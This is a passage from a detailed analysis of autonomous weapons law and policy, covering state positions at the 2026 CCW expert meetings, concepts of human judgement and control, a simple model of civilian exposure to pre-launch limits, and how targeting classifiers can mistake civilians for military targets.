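The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It derives this from existing rules, under which users of a weapon must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects. Artillery shows why the argument is plausible. A gunner cannot steer an unguided shell after firing it, but he has chosen the shell, the aim and the moment, and he knows roughly how far from the target it may land.

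The battery can pass this test without anyone touching it during an engagement. Over open sea, its crew can anticipate what will match the target profile, restrict the sector in which the battery fires and keep civilian air routes out of it. The test is harder for the loitering munition to meet, because what the commander knew about the road at launch becomes less reliable with every minute. The ICRC recommends that states first rule out the systems that are hardest to control and then restrict the rest, using at least the measures listed in the draft, such as limits on target types, duration and area.

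Delegates disagreed mainly about whether states must take those measures. The ICRC said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary from case to case. It called them a minimum and pointed out that they are already general, since they set no maximum area or duration, and that armies already use such measures. Two of them require only that a user "can" do something. Pakistan objected to treating the list as a "menu" from which states pick what suits them, though it preferred to leave the point open if the group could not agree on mandatory wording.

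Canada disagreed, holding that the measures depend on context, are not existing obligations and need not all be applied together, although it accepted that human judgement is essential for deciding how much control an attack needs. Australia could not support wording that would require the measures in all circumstances. Canada's description of current law is largely right, because no general rule of IHL requires every army to set a time limit on every weapon. But the ICRC's case does not depend on such a rule. A commander who sets no limit on how long the munition may search can hardly know who will be on the road when it strikes, and so cannot limit its effects either.

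The American position was fairly close to the ICRC's, despite the wider dispute over a treaty. The United States told the meeting that the IHL rules on attack always require use within a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. It considered the word "can" too weak in the clause on limiting effects, because IHL requires people to limit those effects as necessary, not just to be able to. It disagreed with the ICRC mainly about the remaining measures. It saw practical and legal problems in the clause on changes to mission parameters and said that intervening in an attack or neutralising the weapon is sometimes not feasible.

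A requirement of control over effects depends less on the operator's screen than the Irish proposal does. Like the draft ban on effects that nobody can anticipate, it handles errors that trials have revealed better than hidden ones. Under the ICRC's formula, users must be *able* to anticipate the effects. Nobody could anticipate an error that the trials never revealed, so there is a good argument that control was missing. Canada suggested the wording "effects that can be reasonably anticipated", and Singapore stressed that the law requires a prospective assessment, not perfect prediction. With that qualification, a commander who relied on respectable tests had control throughout. The word "reasonably" is fair to him, since he could not have known better, but it also means that the farmer's death does not count as evidence that anyone lacked control.

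### Judgement before the weapon starts

Israel objected to "human judgement and control" as a single phrase because readers might take it to mean continuing human control over the system. Its delegate said that, in practice, people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also ruled out a duty of constant direct control in its statement before the report's adoption.

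Israel went further than Turkey in one respect. It proposed requiring only that the use of the weapon comply with IHL, however people bring that about. The Chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Israel feared that this would require a human determination for each use.

Norway and Pakistan criticised the same words for the opposite reason. Norway read them as suggesting that a determination before activation is always enough, which the duty of constant care contradicts. Pakistan feared that the determination would become a substitute for control, because a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack will be lawful, however little it could constrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity,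 an ability to act. For example, a commander may plan the search of the road with great care and still have no means of ending it.

Britain made a fuller case that judgement can come first. It said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need, and that it is critical for people to make the legal judgements, which measures of control then put into effect. For example, an officer might decide that the last two kilometres of road are too close to a village, and a boundary in the software would keep the munition out. That boundary may well be more reliable than a tired operator. Pakistan replied, in effect, that people set the boundary too, and that leaving out "human" before "control" invites the idea that a machine could control itself.

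Which human is involved also matters. Under the draft, the weapon could not substantially change its mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Belgium worried that the munition might send such a change to an employee of the manufacturer for approval, and asked for the words "a human operating the system". An employee who approved the change would be a human exercising judgement, but may know nothing about the road.

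Russia left the most room for national discretion. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. A state that counted good design as control would then be very unlikely to fail its own test. Austria, which like Russia had just accepted the report, told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons and warned that many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the application of international law.

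Judgement in advance describes the battery quite well, because its crew must make almost all their decisions before a missile appears. It is much less convincing for the munition, which leaves time for a second look. The unseen misclassification shows a further problem with Israel's wording. Many lawyers would say that a commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has not violated IHL. If control means only that the use complies with IHL, the munition was under control when it killed the farmer.

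### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy has long avoided the word "control" in its main standard. The current version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, from January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every case.

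The flexibility allows the level of judgement to vary with the weapon. For the battery, the appropriate level may be a decision to switch on automatic fire when missiles are expected. The munition may require more, perhaps a second authorisation before it strikes, but the phrase does not specify how much. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says in its summary that people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. In Pakistan's terms, the policy requires users to take care and designers to make human judgement possible. It also requires evidence that the weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions.

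It is less certain than at the start of 2026 that this policy is still in force unchanged. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September. He feared that the revision would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail human judgement. He credited the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons function as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow for termination, so American practice is more concrete than the flexible phrase suggests. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured updating the definitions over replacing them. No revised directive appears to have become public by 4 December, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide.

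The organisation around the directive is changing more visibly. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the armed forces' adoption of drones and robots. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command does not change the standard for human judgement, but it adds pressure to field weapons quickly.

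Congress may write the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". That would be stricter than the directive's design clause, because a designer can make judgement possible without anyone exercising it. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the bill does not specify what that judgement would look like. An operator who trusts the word "tank" has exercised some judgement, and the wording of the directive and the bill leaves unclear whether that is enough.

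### Meaningful human control

Campaigners promoted the main rival to the American phrase, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation named after the First Additional Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, popularised the term in 2013 and wanted it to apply to individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. In a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what such control needs, including accurate information for the user about the technology and the context in which it operates. Belgium reminded delegates in September 2026 that many states had started from this concept and that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise.

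The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the concept more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person accepts as their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

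One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If a commander would spare an object because it is civilian, the weapon's behaviour must change when the object is civilian. The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

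Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly. The battery can be under meaningful human control if it reliably holds fire for civilian aircraft and a responsible officer understands how it does so. An operator who approves every strike may still lack meaningful control if the approval makes no difference to whether civilians are hit.

This account gives a clearer answer about the tractor than any of the positions in Geneva. The commander wanted the munition to attack tanks and spare farmers, but it treated them alike, so tracking failed regardless of how carefully everyone had planned or how little the operator could see. Tracing may also have failed if nobody on the design team or in the army understood how the classifier behaves around farm machinery.

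It is unclear how much failure the tracking condition allows. Every classifier and every soldier makes some mistakes, so if one misidentified tractor shows that nobody had meaningful control, no army has ever had it. If control only requires that the weapon respond to the right facts most of the time, someone still has to decide how often, because the philosophical account gives no number. The account also gives the operator nothing to do during the attack, so it is more useful to an engineer testing the munition against pictures of farm machinery.

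### From control to command

Some researchers would drop "control" in favour of "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes that machines have little autonomy and people micromanage them. They write that the human role moves from control to command as robots become more autonomous. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which treats control as the narrower task of making sure subordinates carry out orders, while command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability.

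Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A leader states an operation's purpose, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to decide locally how to achieve it. The leader also assigns roles, sets constraints and monitors the situation. The complaint about micromanagement applies to Sri Lanka's demand for real-time control, but much less to the positions of the ICRC, Norway and Pakistan, which did not ask for constant direct control.

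The battery fits the model reasonably well, since its commander sets the rules of engagement and leaves the firing to the machine. The munition searching the road fits less well, because it does not understand the purpose of its orders as a human subordinate would. A lieutenant ordered to stop armoured vehicles would hold fire on seeing a farmer and a trailer of hay. Australian doctrine makes trust depend on competence at the assigned task, and the munition cannot tell this tractor from a tank. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. A commander who monitored the mission as they recommend would receive a mistaken report that the munition had destroyed a tank.

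## Limits set before launch: target, area, time and number of strikes

Limits set before launch can protect civilians even if neither the commander nor the operator ever learns that the weapon is faulty, whereas an abort button helps only when somebody suspects a mistake. Suppose a weapon mistakes tractors for tanks. If its commander keeps it away from farms, or lets it search for ten minutes instead of two hours, it will encounter fewer tractors and put fewer farmers in danger.

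Suppose a drone with eight small missiles searches farmland for armoured vehicles. Before launch, its commander can limit what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and its designers can stop the software from loosening those limits in flight. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS includes all five among its measures for human judgement and control. How well they protect the farmers depends mainly on how many civilian vehicles the drone comes across and how often it mistakes one for a target.

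### A simple model of exposure

A short formula combines these two quantities:

Expected wrongful engagements = civilian objects met per km² per hour × area in km² × hours × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of examined civilian objects that the system classifies as targets. If the expected number of wrongful engagements is N, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), where e is about 2.718.

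All the figures in this example are invented. The drone meets 0.4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, and its false-positive rate in trials was 0.5%. If it searches 50 km² for two hours, it examines 40 civilian vehicles, and N is 0.4 × 50 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.2. The chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 18%. This matches a direct calculation, in which the chance that it classifies all 40 correctly is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%.

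The commander could instead limit the drone to 10 km² and half an hour. It would then examine two civilian vehicles, and the chance of a wrongful attack would be about 1%. But the error rate can be higher in the field than in trials, because the battlefield contains things the testers left out. The last column of the table shows what happens if the error rate in the field is ten times as high.

| Search | Civilian vehicles examined | At the tested rate (0.5%) | At ten times the tested rate (5%) |
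|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² for two hours | 40 | 0.2 wrongful attacks expected; chance of at least one about 18% | 2 expected; about 86% |
| 10 km² for half an hour | 2 | 0.01 expected; about 1% | 0.1 expected; about 10% |

The tighter limits cut the expected number of wrongful attacks by a factor of twenty, whatever the error rate is. Even if the true error rate is ten times the rate measured in trials, the short search would be expected to cause half as many wrongful attacks as the long search would at the measured rate. The commander knows the size of the search area he has set, even though he cannot know the true error rate.

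A drone that searches a twentieth as much will also find about a twentieth as many tanks, unless the commander knows where to look. If he sends it out twenty times to make up the difference, the small risks add up to the original 0.2. Short searches therefore protect civilians only if he leaves some ground unsearched or uses the time between flights to check who is there. Both are easier for an army with good reconnaissance than for one that is searching because it has none.

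The model also assumes that errors are independent, so one mistake does not make another more likely. In practice, a classifier that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably do the same with every tractor of that make. Suppose the drone has a 2.5% chance of meeting a convoy of eight lorries and classifying them all as tanks, and makes no other errors. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still 0.2, so a commander who looked only at the average would see no difference. But the chance of any wrongful attack is now 2.5% instead of 18%, and if it happens, the drone destroys all eight lorries.

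The model also assumes that he knows how many civilians are in the area, although a harvest, a market day or an evacuation can change the number within hours. It leaves out anyone standing next to a real tank, so it cannot replace an assessment of proportionality. It is still a rough version of an assessment the United States proposed in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegation wanted the measures to include an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including civilian deaths, injuries and damage. The delegation added that how thorough the assessment can be depends on the time available.

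### Area and duration

An area limit is usually a boundary in the weapon's navigation software. It works only while the weapon can determine its position, and both sides in Ukraine routinely jam satellite navigation. A time limit needs only a clock, so a drone with a 30-minute timer will still end its search on time if jamming has caused it to drift out of its area. A commander therefore has good reason to set both limits.

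China objected to the references to scale, duration and geographical scope. Its delegate called them "quite limiting" and wanted the paragraph to mention only types of targets. He argued that different battles call for different ways of complying with IHL. The draft contained no figures, so it allowed for the different limits that the open sea and a town would need. China had already joined other states in adopting the Group's 2023 report, which, according to Digital Watch, said that states should limit the duration and scope of operations as well as target types.

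China's proposal would also have kept the limit on target type, which a misclassification defeats most easily. If a classifier labels a tractor "tank", a tanks-only rule won't prevent a strike on it, whereas a boundary or a timer stops the drone regardless of how it classifies the object.

The United States wanted to add the word "adjust", because it is sometimes better to change the time or place of an attack than to restrict its extent. The model supports this. If the commander launches the drone at two in the morning, when a tenth as many civilian vehicles are about, N falls from 0.2 to 0.02, although the drone still searches 50 km² for two hours. To choose that time, he needs to know the local traffic.

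The American position on how long a weapon may stay active was weaker. The delegation objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner" because IHL does not impose time limits in the abstract. It preferred a rule, modelled on the CCW's protocol on mines, that users deactivate the weapon where feasible once it no longer serves its military purpose. A drone looking for tanks serves its purpose for as long as there may be tanks to find, so under that rule it could keep searching into the morning, when the farmers return to their fields.

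### Number of engagements

On the day the Group of Experts opened its final session, a former member of the American delegation wrote in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that the Group had already reached consensus on non-binding measures that included limits on target types and on the number of engagements. But the Chair's suggestions that week left out the number of engagements.

One possible argument for deleting the cap is that the phrase "scale of operation" already covers the number of strikes. Norway accepted this but wanted the cap back because it gives users concrete guidance. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and Nigeria also asked for its return, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair mentioned "relevant measures" without listing them when he presented the final report a week later, so his account does not show whether the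 cap was restored.

In the model, at the higher error rate, the drone on its long search makes two wrongful attacks on average and carries enough missiles for eight. If there are no tanks in the area and the commander allows only one strike, the drone can destroy at most one civilian vehicle, and the expected number falls from 2 to about 0.86. The chance that it destroys one is still about 86%, because the cap takes effect only after the first missile.

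A drone limited to one strike may use it on a tank and so spare a tractor it would have met later. But the limit doesn't change the chance that the first strike is on a tractor, which depends on how many tractors the drone mistakes for tanks compared with how many real tanks it finds. If it would attack two of each over the whole search without the limit, the first target is as likely to be a tractor as a tank.

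A cap on strikes is most valuable when errors cluster. With a limit of one strike, the drone that meets the convoy destroys one lorry and leaves seven. Norway wanted to limit how many engagements a weapon may carry out before it needs some kind of reauthorisation, which would give the commander a chance to reconsider after each strike or group of strikes. He can use this chance only if he has information from another source, such as a second drone or a report from the ground. If he receives only the message "tank destroyed", he has good reason to authorise the next strike.

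### Changes to the mission parameters

These limits offer little protection if the software can relax them. Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

Israel wanted to bar the weapon from changing its parameters only "in a way that would violate IHL". It argued that a system may lawfully update itself within legal and technical constraints set beforehand, without human involvement at that moment. China feared that the clause could lead to constant human control and would rule out reliable advance authorisation by a human.

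Advance authorisation can still include a firm limit. The commander can allow the drone to search 10 km² and to extend this to 20 km² if it finds nothing. He then has to look for civilians in all 20 km² and base his risk estimate on the whole area. Turkey's statement on navigation and self-protection, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, is also compatible with a firm limit. A drone could, for example, fly around a thunderstorm without human approval.

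Israel's wording would permit much more. If a change only has to comply with IHL, the drone could enter a valley nobody had considered, as long as the search there turned out to be lawful. The commander's estimate would then apply to a different mission from the one the drone was flying.

### Military objectives by nature

A limit on target types depends on the classifier, but it can still reduce errors, because it is easier to tell a warship from a fishing boat than a fighter's pick-up truck from a farmer's. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

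An object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use. A mountain pass may qualify because of where it lies, and a hotel because an army is about to turn it into a barracks. These reasons can disappear while the object looks the same, as with the bus in the ICRC's working paper. A commander might select the bus as a target at noon, when soldiers are aboard. If the weapon finds it at two o'clock, when it is taking families home, the bus is no longer a lawful target, even though the weapon has identified it correctly.

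The restriction prevents this error because a tank does not become a civilian vehicle within a few hours. It protects the farmer less, because the drone has labelled his tractor "tank" and therefore treats it as a military objective by nature. It also doesn't cover every change in a real tank's situation, since the crew may be trying to surrender. The ICRC claims only that the risk of hitting a protected civilian object is significantly lower, which is fair.

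Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons. The ICRC's proposal also faces a more specific military objection. Many fighters travel in pick-ups and vans or on motorcycles, and command posts are often in ordinary houses. An army that followed the rule could not use autonomous weapons against any of these targets, and its enemy would have a reason to move troops in civilian vehicles, which would put other drivers at greater risk.

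The ICRC's rule would still allow a soldier to attack the pick-up with a remotely piloted drone or a guided missile, but the army loses that option when jamming cuts the radio link. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. Without a link, however, nobody can check whether the pick-up is still carrying fighters. The rule therefore restricts an army most in the conditions where a bus or a pick-up is most likely to have changed hands unnoticed.

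### Weapons that target people

The ICRC also proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain lawful, even though tanks have soldiers inside, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

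The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of violating IHL. Besides civilians, it is concerned about soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and about the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting so as to leave no survivors. A soldier's uniform looks the same before and after surrender. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to criminals and terrorists, and to police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning about armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

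The exposure model supports the ban for a simpler reason, which is that civilians far outnumber civilian vehicles. Suppose a weapon that targets fighters searches one square kilometre around a village for half an hour, meets civilians at a rate of 100 per square kilometre per hour, and has the same false-positive rate of 0.5%. It examines 50 civilians, N is 0.25, and the chance that it attacks at least one is about 22%. The drone looking for tanks had a lower risk even though it searched 50 km² for two hours. These figures are also invented, and a better classifier would lower the risk, but it would have to be much better because telling fighters from civilians is also harder than identifying tanks.

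Armies have serious reasons to want such weapons. Infantry are lawful targets and do much of the fighting, and a small outpost under attack at night may have too few soldiers to aim at everyone approaching. According to Just Security, governments that hesitate to accept new rules are also reluctant to give up technology that could bring a military advantage or even reduce civilian harm through more precise attacks. Governments can also come to regret a ban of this kind. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they wanted the option of using them against a Russian invasion.

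A defender might therefore prefer a strict limit on area to a ban on the whole class of weapons. If the army confines the weapon to a fenced strip that civilians never enter, the civilian density in the model is close to zero, and so is the risk to civilians. The demilitarised zone between the two Koreas seems ideal for such a limit, but the limit would not protect someone who is surrendering. North Korean soldiers have crossed the zone on foot to defect, and a sensor that reacts to people would treat them as attackers.

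The case for this ban is stronger than the case for restricting weapons to military objectives by nature. Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on behaviour and can change in a second, while most tanks remain lawful targets for the whole battle. The ban would still deprive defenders of a useful weapon, and a calculation about villages is unlikely to persuade states that expect an invasion to accept it.

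### How existing weapons apply the limits

Armed forces have used limits of this kind for decades. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships, has a range of only a few kilometres. Its crew can restrict the directions in which it may fire and switch it to automatic only when they expect an attack. Hardly any civilian aircraft fly low and close to a ship on the open sea, so the crew can accept a fairly crude target profile based on speed and course, though the same settings would be reckless beside an airport.

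The profile can fail even at sea. During a naval exercise in the Pacific in 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members survived. An empty sky normally protects against such accidents, but this aircraft was in the area on purpose.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. Before launch, its users program in the radar signals to look for and the area to search. Each munition carries one warhead, so it can strike only once, and its fuel limits how long it can search. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, and its signal usually differs from that of a civilian ship or airport. In these respects the Harpy comes close to what the ICRC recommends.

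The Harpy's seeker detects radio waves, not people, so it will attack a radar parked beside a block of flats just as it would one in a desert. Its users have to exclude such places when they draw the search area, which requires knowing where the enemy's mobile radars may go. They also have to count how many Harpies they launch together, because twenty can make twenty strikes.

### When civilians arrive after launch

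Limits set before launch do not adjust when civilians later enter the search area. Suppose that half an hour after the drone's launch, displaced families drive into the area, and the density of civilian vehicles rises from 0.4 to 4 per square kilometre per hour. At the tested error rate, the expected number of wrongful attacks during the two-hour search over 50 km² rises to 1.55, and the chance of at least one rises from 18% to about 79%. The half-hour search over 10 km² would have ended by then, with a risk of about 1%.

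Halving the area and halving the time have the same effect in the formula, but a shorter mission also makes the commander's estimate more reliable, because he knows more about who will be in the area in the next ten minutes than about who will be there in two hours. He still needs to look again before the next launch. If he sent the drone on another half-hour search just as the families arrived, the chance of a wrongful attack would be about 10%.

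If the commander does not hear about the families or can no longer reach the drone, their safety depends on the limits he set when he thought the roads were empty, and on whatever safeguards the designers built into the drone for this case.

Finland stressed in the United Nations debate that onboard software can abort an attack. Designers could use this ability without relying on the classifier to recognise a mistake. For instance, the drone could break off its search if it detects many more vehicles than the commander expected, whether or not it can distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones. But it would also break off on detecting a large column of real tanks, so a commander looking for that column might well switch the function off.

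## How a targeting system takes a civilian for a target

A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank goes through the same steps as one that finds a real tank. No part breaks down, and the drone reports no fault. The cause may be a blurred image, a vague list of targets, or the pictures engineers chose years before the flight to train the software.

### From the sensor to the missile

The drone searching farmland for armoured vehicles might use a camera and a neural network. Engineers train such a network by running thousands of labelled pictures through it and adjusting its internal settings until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. They never write down what a tank looks like, so they cannot look up which features the trained network relies on.

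The camera produces a grid of brightness values, in which a distant tractor may cover a few hundred pixels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition by radar into two stages. Detection finds regions of the image that may contain a target, and classification assigns each region to a category. Software for camera images works in much the same way, though many current networks do both in one pass.

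For each region, the network computes a raw number z for every class it knows. A common formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

Score of class i = e^(zᵢ) / sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j

Suppose the classes are tank, military truck and civilian car, and the raw numbers for the tractor are 4, 1.5 and 0. The scores are then about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The network has no class for tractors, but the scores must add up to 1, so it classifies the tractor as a tank with a score of 0.91. Other networks score each class separately, which allows every score to be low for an unfamiliar object but doesn't guarantee it.

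The designers also choose a threshold, say 0.9, above which the software treats the object as a target. A threshold of 0.95 would have spared this tractor but also some tanks half hidden under trees, so an army under attack has a reason to lower the threshold. The drone fires if the score is above the threshold and the object is within the limits set before launch.

Designers can require the same label in several successive frames, which removes errors caused by a flicker or a wisp of smoke. But the tractor looks almost the same in ten frames taken within a second, so it will probably get the same wrong label in all of them.

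### A profile that civilians also fit

Sometimes a system's target list includes types of vehicle that civilians also use. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a test set with three classes of military vehicle. One contains tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment, but another includes unarmoured cars that an army has adapted, and the third includes general-purpose trucks. Armies often buy the same trucks as haulage firms. The researchers built these classes to test tracking software, not to choose targets, but a weapon that used them as its target list could destroy a haulage firm's truck without making a technical error.

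Simpler weapons can have the same problem. If a target profile consists of a hot engine, a certain length and a certain speed, a coach full of passengers may match it as well as a troop carrier. Better sensors would only measure the match more precisely. The designers would have to add to the profile a feature that only military vehicles have, and for lorries and pick-ups there may be none that a sensor can detect from the air.

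### Recognising an object and judging its status

Even a network that never misclassified an object could attack people whom the law protects. A camera can show that a man is carrying a rifle, but not whether he is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. An army truck may be serving as an ambulance. In a thermal image, a soldier too badly wounded to fight may look just like one lying down to shoot. In each case the label "armed man", "army truck" or "soldier" is correct, but attacking would still be unlawful.

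*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that a system may identify enemy combatants correctly and still miss facts that bear on whether anyone should attack them. Wood and Rebera doubt that designers can train a system on every factor that might matter. In one of their examples, security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, a guard checks the video, and nothing happens. An autonomous weapon running the same software could attack that person. They want armies to rely more on the trained judgement of the people who use these systems. That judgement works in their example because the guard has the video and the time to watch it.

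To train a network to recognise "fighters" directly, engineers would need people to label the training pictures, and those people can tell little about a man's legal status from a still image of him with a rifle. Accuracy figures measure how often the network's output matches the labels. If the labellers took every armed man for a fighter, the network could score 99% in a test and still mistake every armed shepherd for a fighter.

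### Poor images and unfamiliar surroundings

A sensor often records too little detail for any software to tell a civilian from a target. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied person detection in HIT-UAV, a public collection of thermal images that drones took from heights of 60 to 130 metres. An average person fills 0.09% of the image, and the smallest are about 4 pixels wide and 12 high, which is hardly enough to show whether someone is holding a rifle or a rake. Zhang and Su point out that warm pavement and leftover heat from vehicles can closely resemble a pedestrian at this resolution. When they placed the same figures against different backgrounds, the detector's confidence changed.

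*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general image model on footage from the war in Ukraine. Without extra training, the model sorted 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos into types such as armoured personnel carrier and military truck. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, a difference the researchers attribute to the quality of the videos. An army that had tested the model only on the two better videos would have expected more than 80% accuracy everywhere. The figures cover confusion between types of military vehicle, so they don't measure how often the model would take a civilian vehicle for a military one.

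Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested publicly available detectors on a simpler task, finding people and vehicles. With several European defence companies, they ran the detectors on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway, some with snow, rain or trees in the way. The best detector approached an average precision of 30%, where 100% would mean finding every object without a false alarm. The study counted civilian and military vehicles as one class, so it doesn't measure confusion between them either. It does suggest that software trained on everyday pictures struggles with military footage even when it doesn't have to identify civilians. The researchers conclude that developers still need military training data, which armies have but rarely publish, so the systems in use may be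 considerably better.

More training data will not necessarily help if a network learns the wrong thing from it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the vehicles in radar images and trained networks on what was left. On MSTAR, a standard collection of ten types of military vehicle, a network given only a thin frame of ground around the blacked-out area still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Presumably each type was recorded on its own patch of ground, and the network learned to recognise the patch.

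The same shortcut appeared in ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. It was right on 96.8% of other pictures from those scenes, but on only 22.8% of pictures from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the lower figure to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A model that others had trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

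This is a preprint by a single author, and it cannot show how often a network mistakes a tractor for a tank, because the newer collection contains only civilian vehicles. But the same shortcut could put a farmer in danger. If an army photographs its tanks on muddy training grounds and gets its tractor pictures from farm catalogues, the network may learn to classify a vehicle in deep mud as a tank.

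### Training data with civilians missing

A network can only learn the difference between a tank and a tractor if its training data include tractors. *MilCivVeh*, a dataset described in *AutoDetect* (2025), contains 1,456 images with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. It has no label for civilian lorries, so a network trained on it alone would be likely to classify one as a military truck. The dataset was built for experiments on tampering with training data, and *AutoDetect* stresses that images like those in the dataset are scarce. It therefore did not need to cover all civilian traffic, but a weapons developer's dataset would.

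Scarcity also leads researchers to use whatever footage they can find. The tracking benchmark with the three military classes draws on videos from Telegram, X and YouTube. People post videos of armoured columns under fire far more often than videos of a farmer driving home, so such a collection may contain little ordinary traffic. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise KIIT-MiTA, a set of drone images of military scenes, for not accounting for the variety of real conditions.

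Shaya's experiments show that when training images from one angle are missing for only some vehicle types, a network can recognize those types less accurately than when the images are missing for all types. He trained a network on radar images taken at a shallow angle of 15 degrees and tested it on images taken at a steep 60 degrees. With no steep images in its training, the network identified 22.4% of the test images correctly. He then added steep images for 30 of the 40 types. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9%, and the network labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to treat any vehicle seen from the steep angle as one of those 30. An army's collection is likely to include images of tanks from every angle but of tractors from only a few, and this kind of uneven coverage produced the worst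 results in the experiments.

In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots warned that weapons trained on biased data would reproduce racism, sexism and prejudice against disabled people, with lethal results. Its statement gave no measurements, but the mechanism is the same as with the muddy tanks. If most men in a training set who wear a certain kind of clothing are fighters, the network may be more likely to classify anyone wearing it as a fighter. It may also mistake someone walking with a crutch for a fighter if most of the similar shapes in its training data were people carrying long weapons.

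Opponents can cause errors on purpose, by disguising military vehicles or by tampering with the pictures developers collect. The law of war permits camouflage and decoys but forbids fighters from posing as civilians in order to kill. If fighters do it anyway, the other side will be tempted to widen its target profiles, and wider profiles will match more civilians.

### Confidence and calibration

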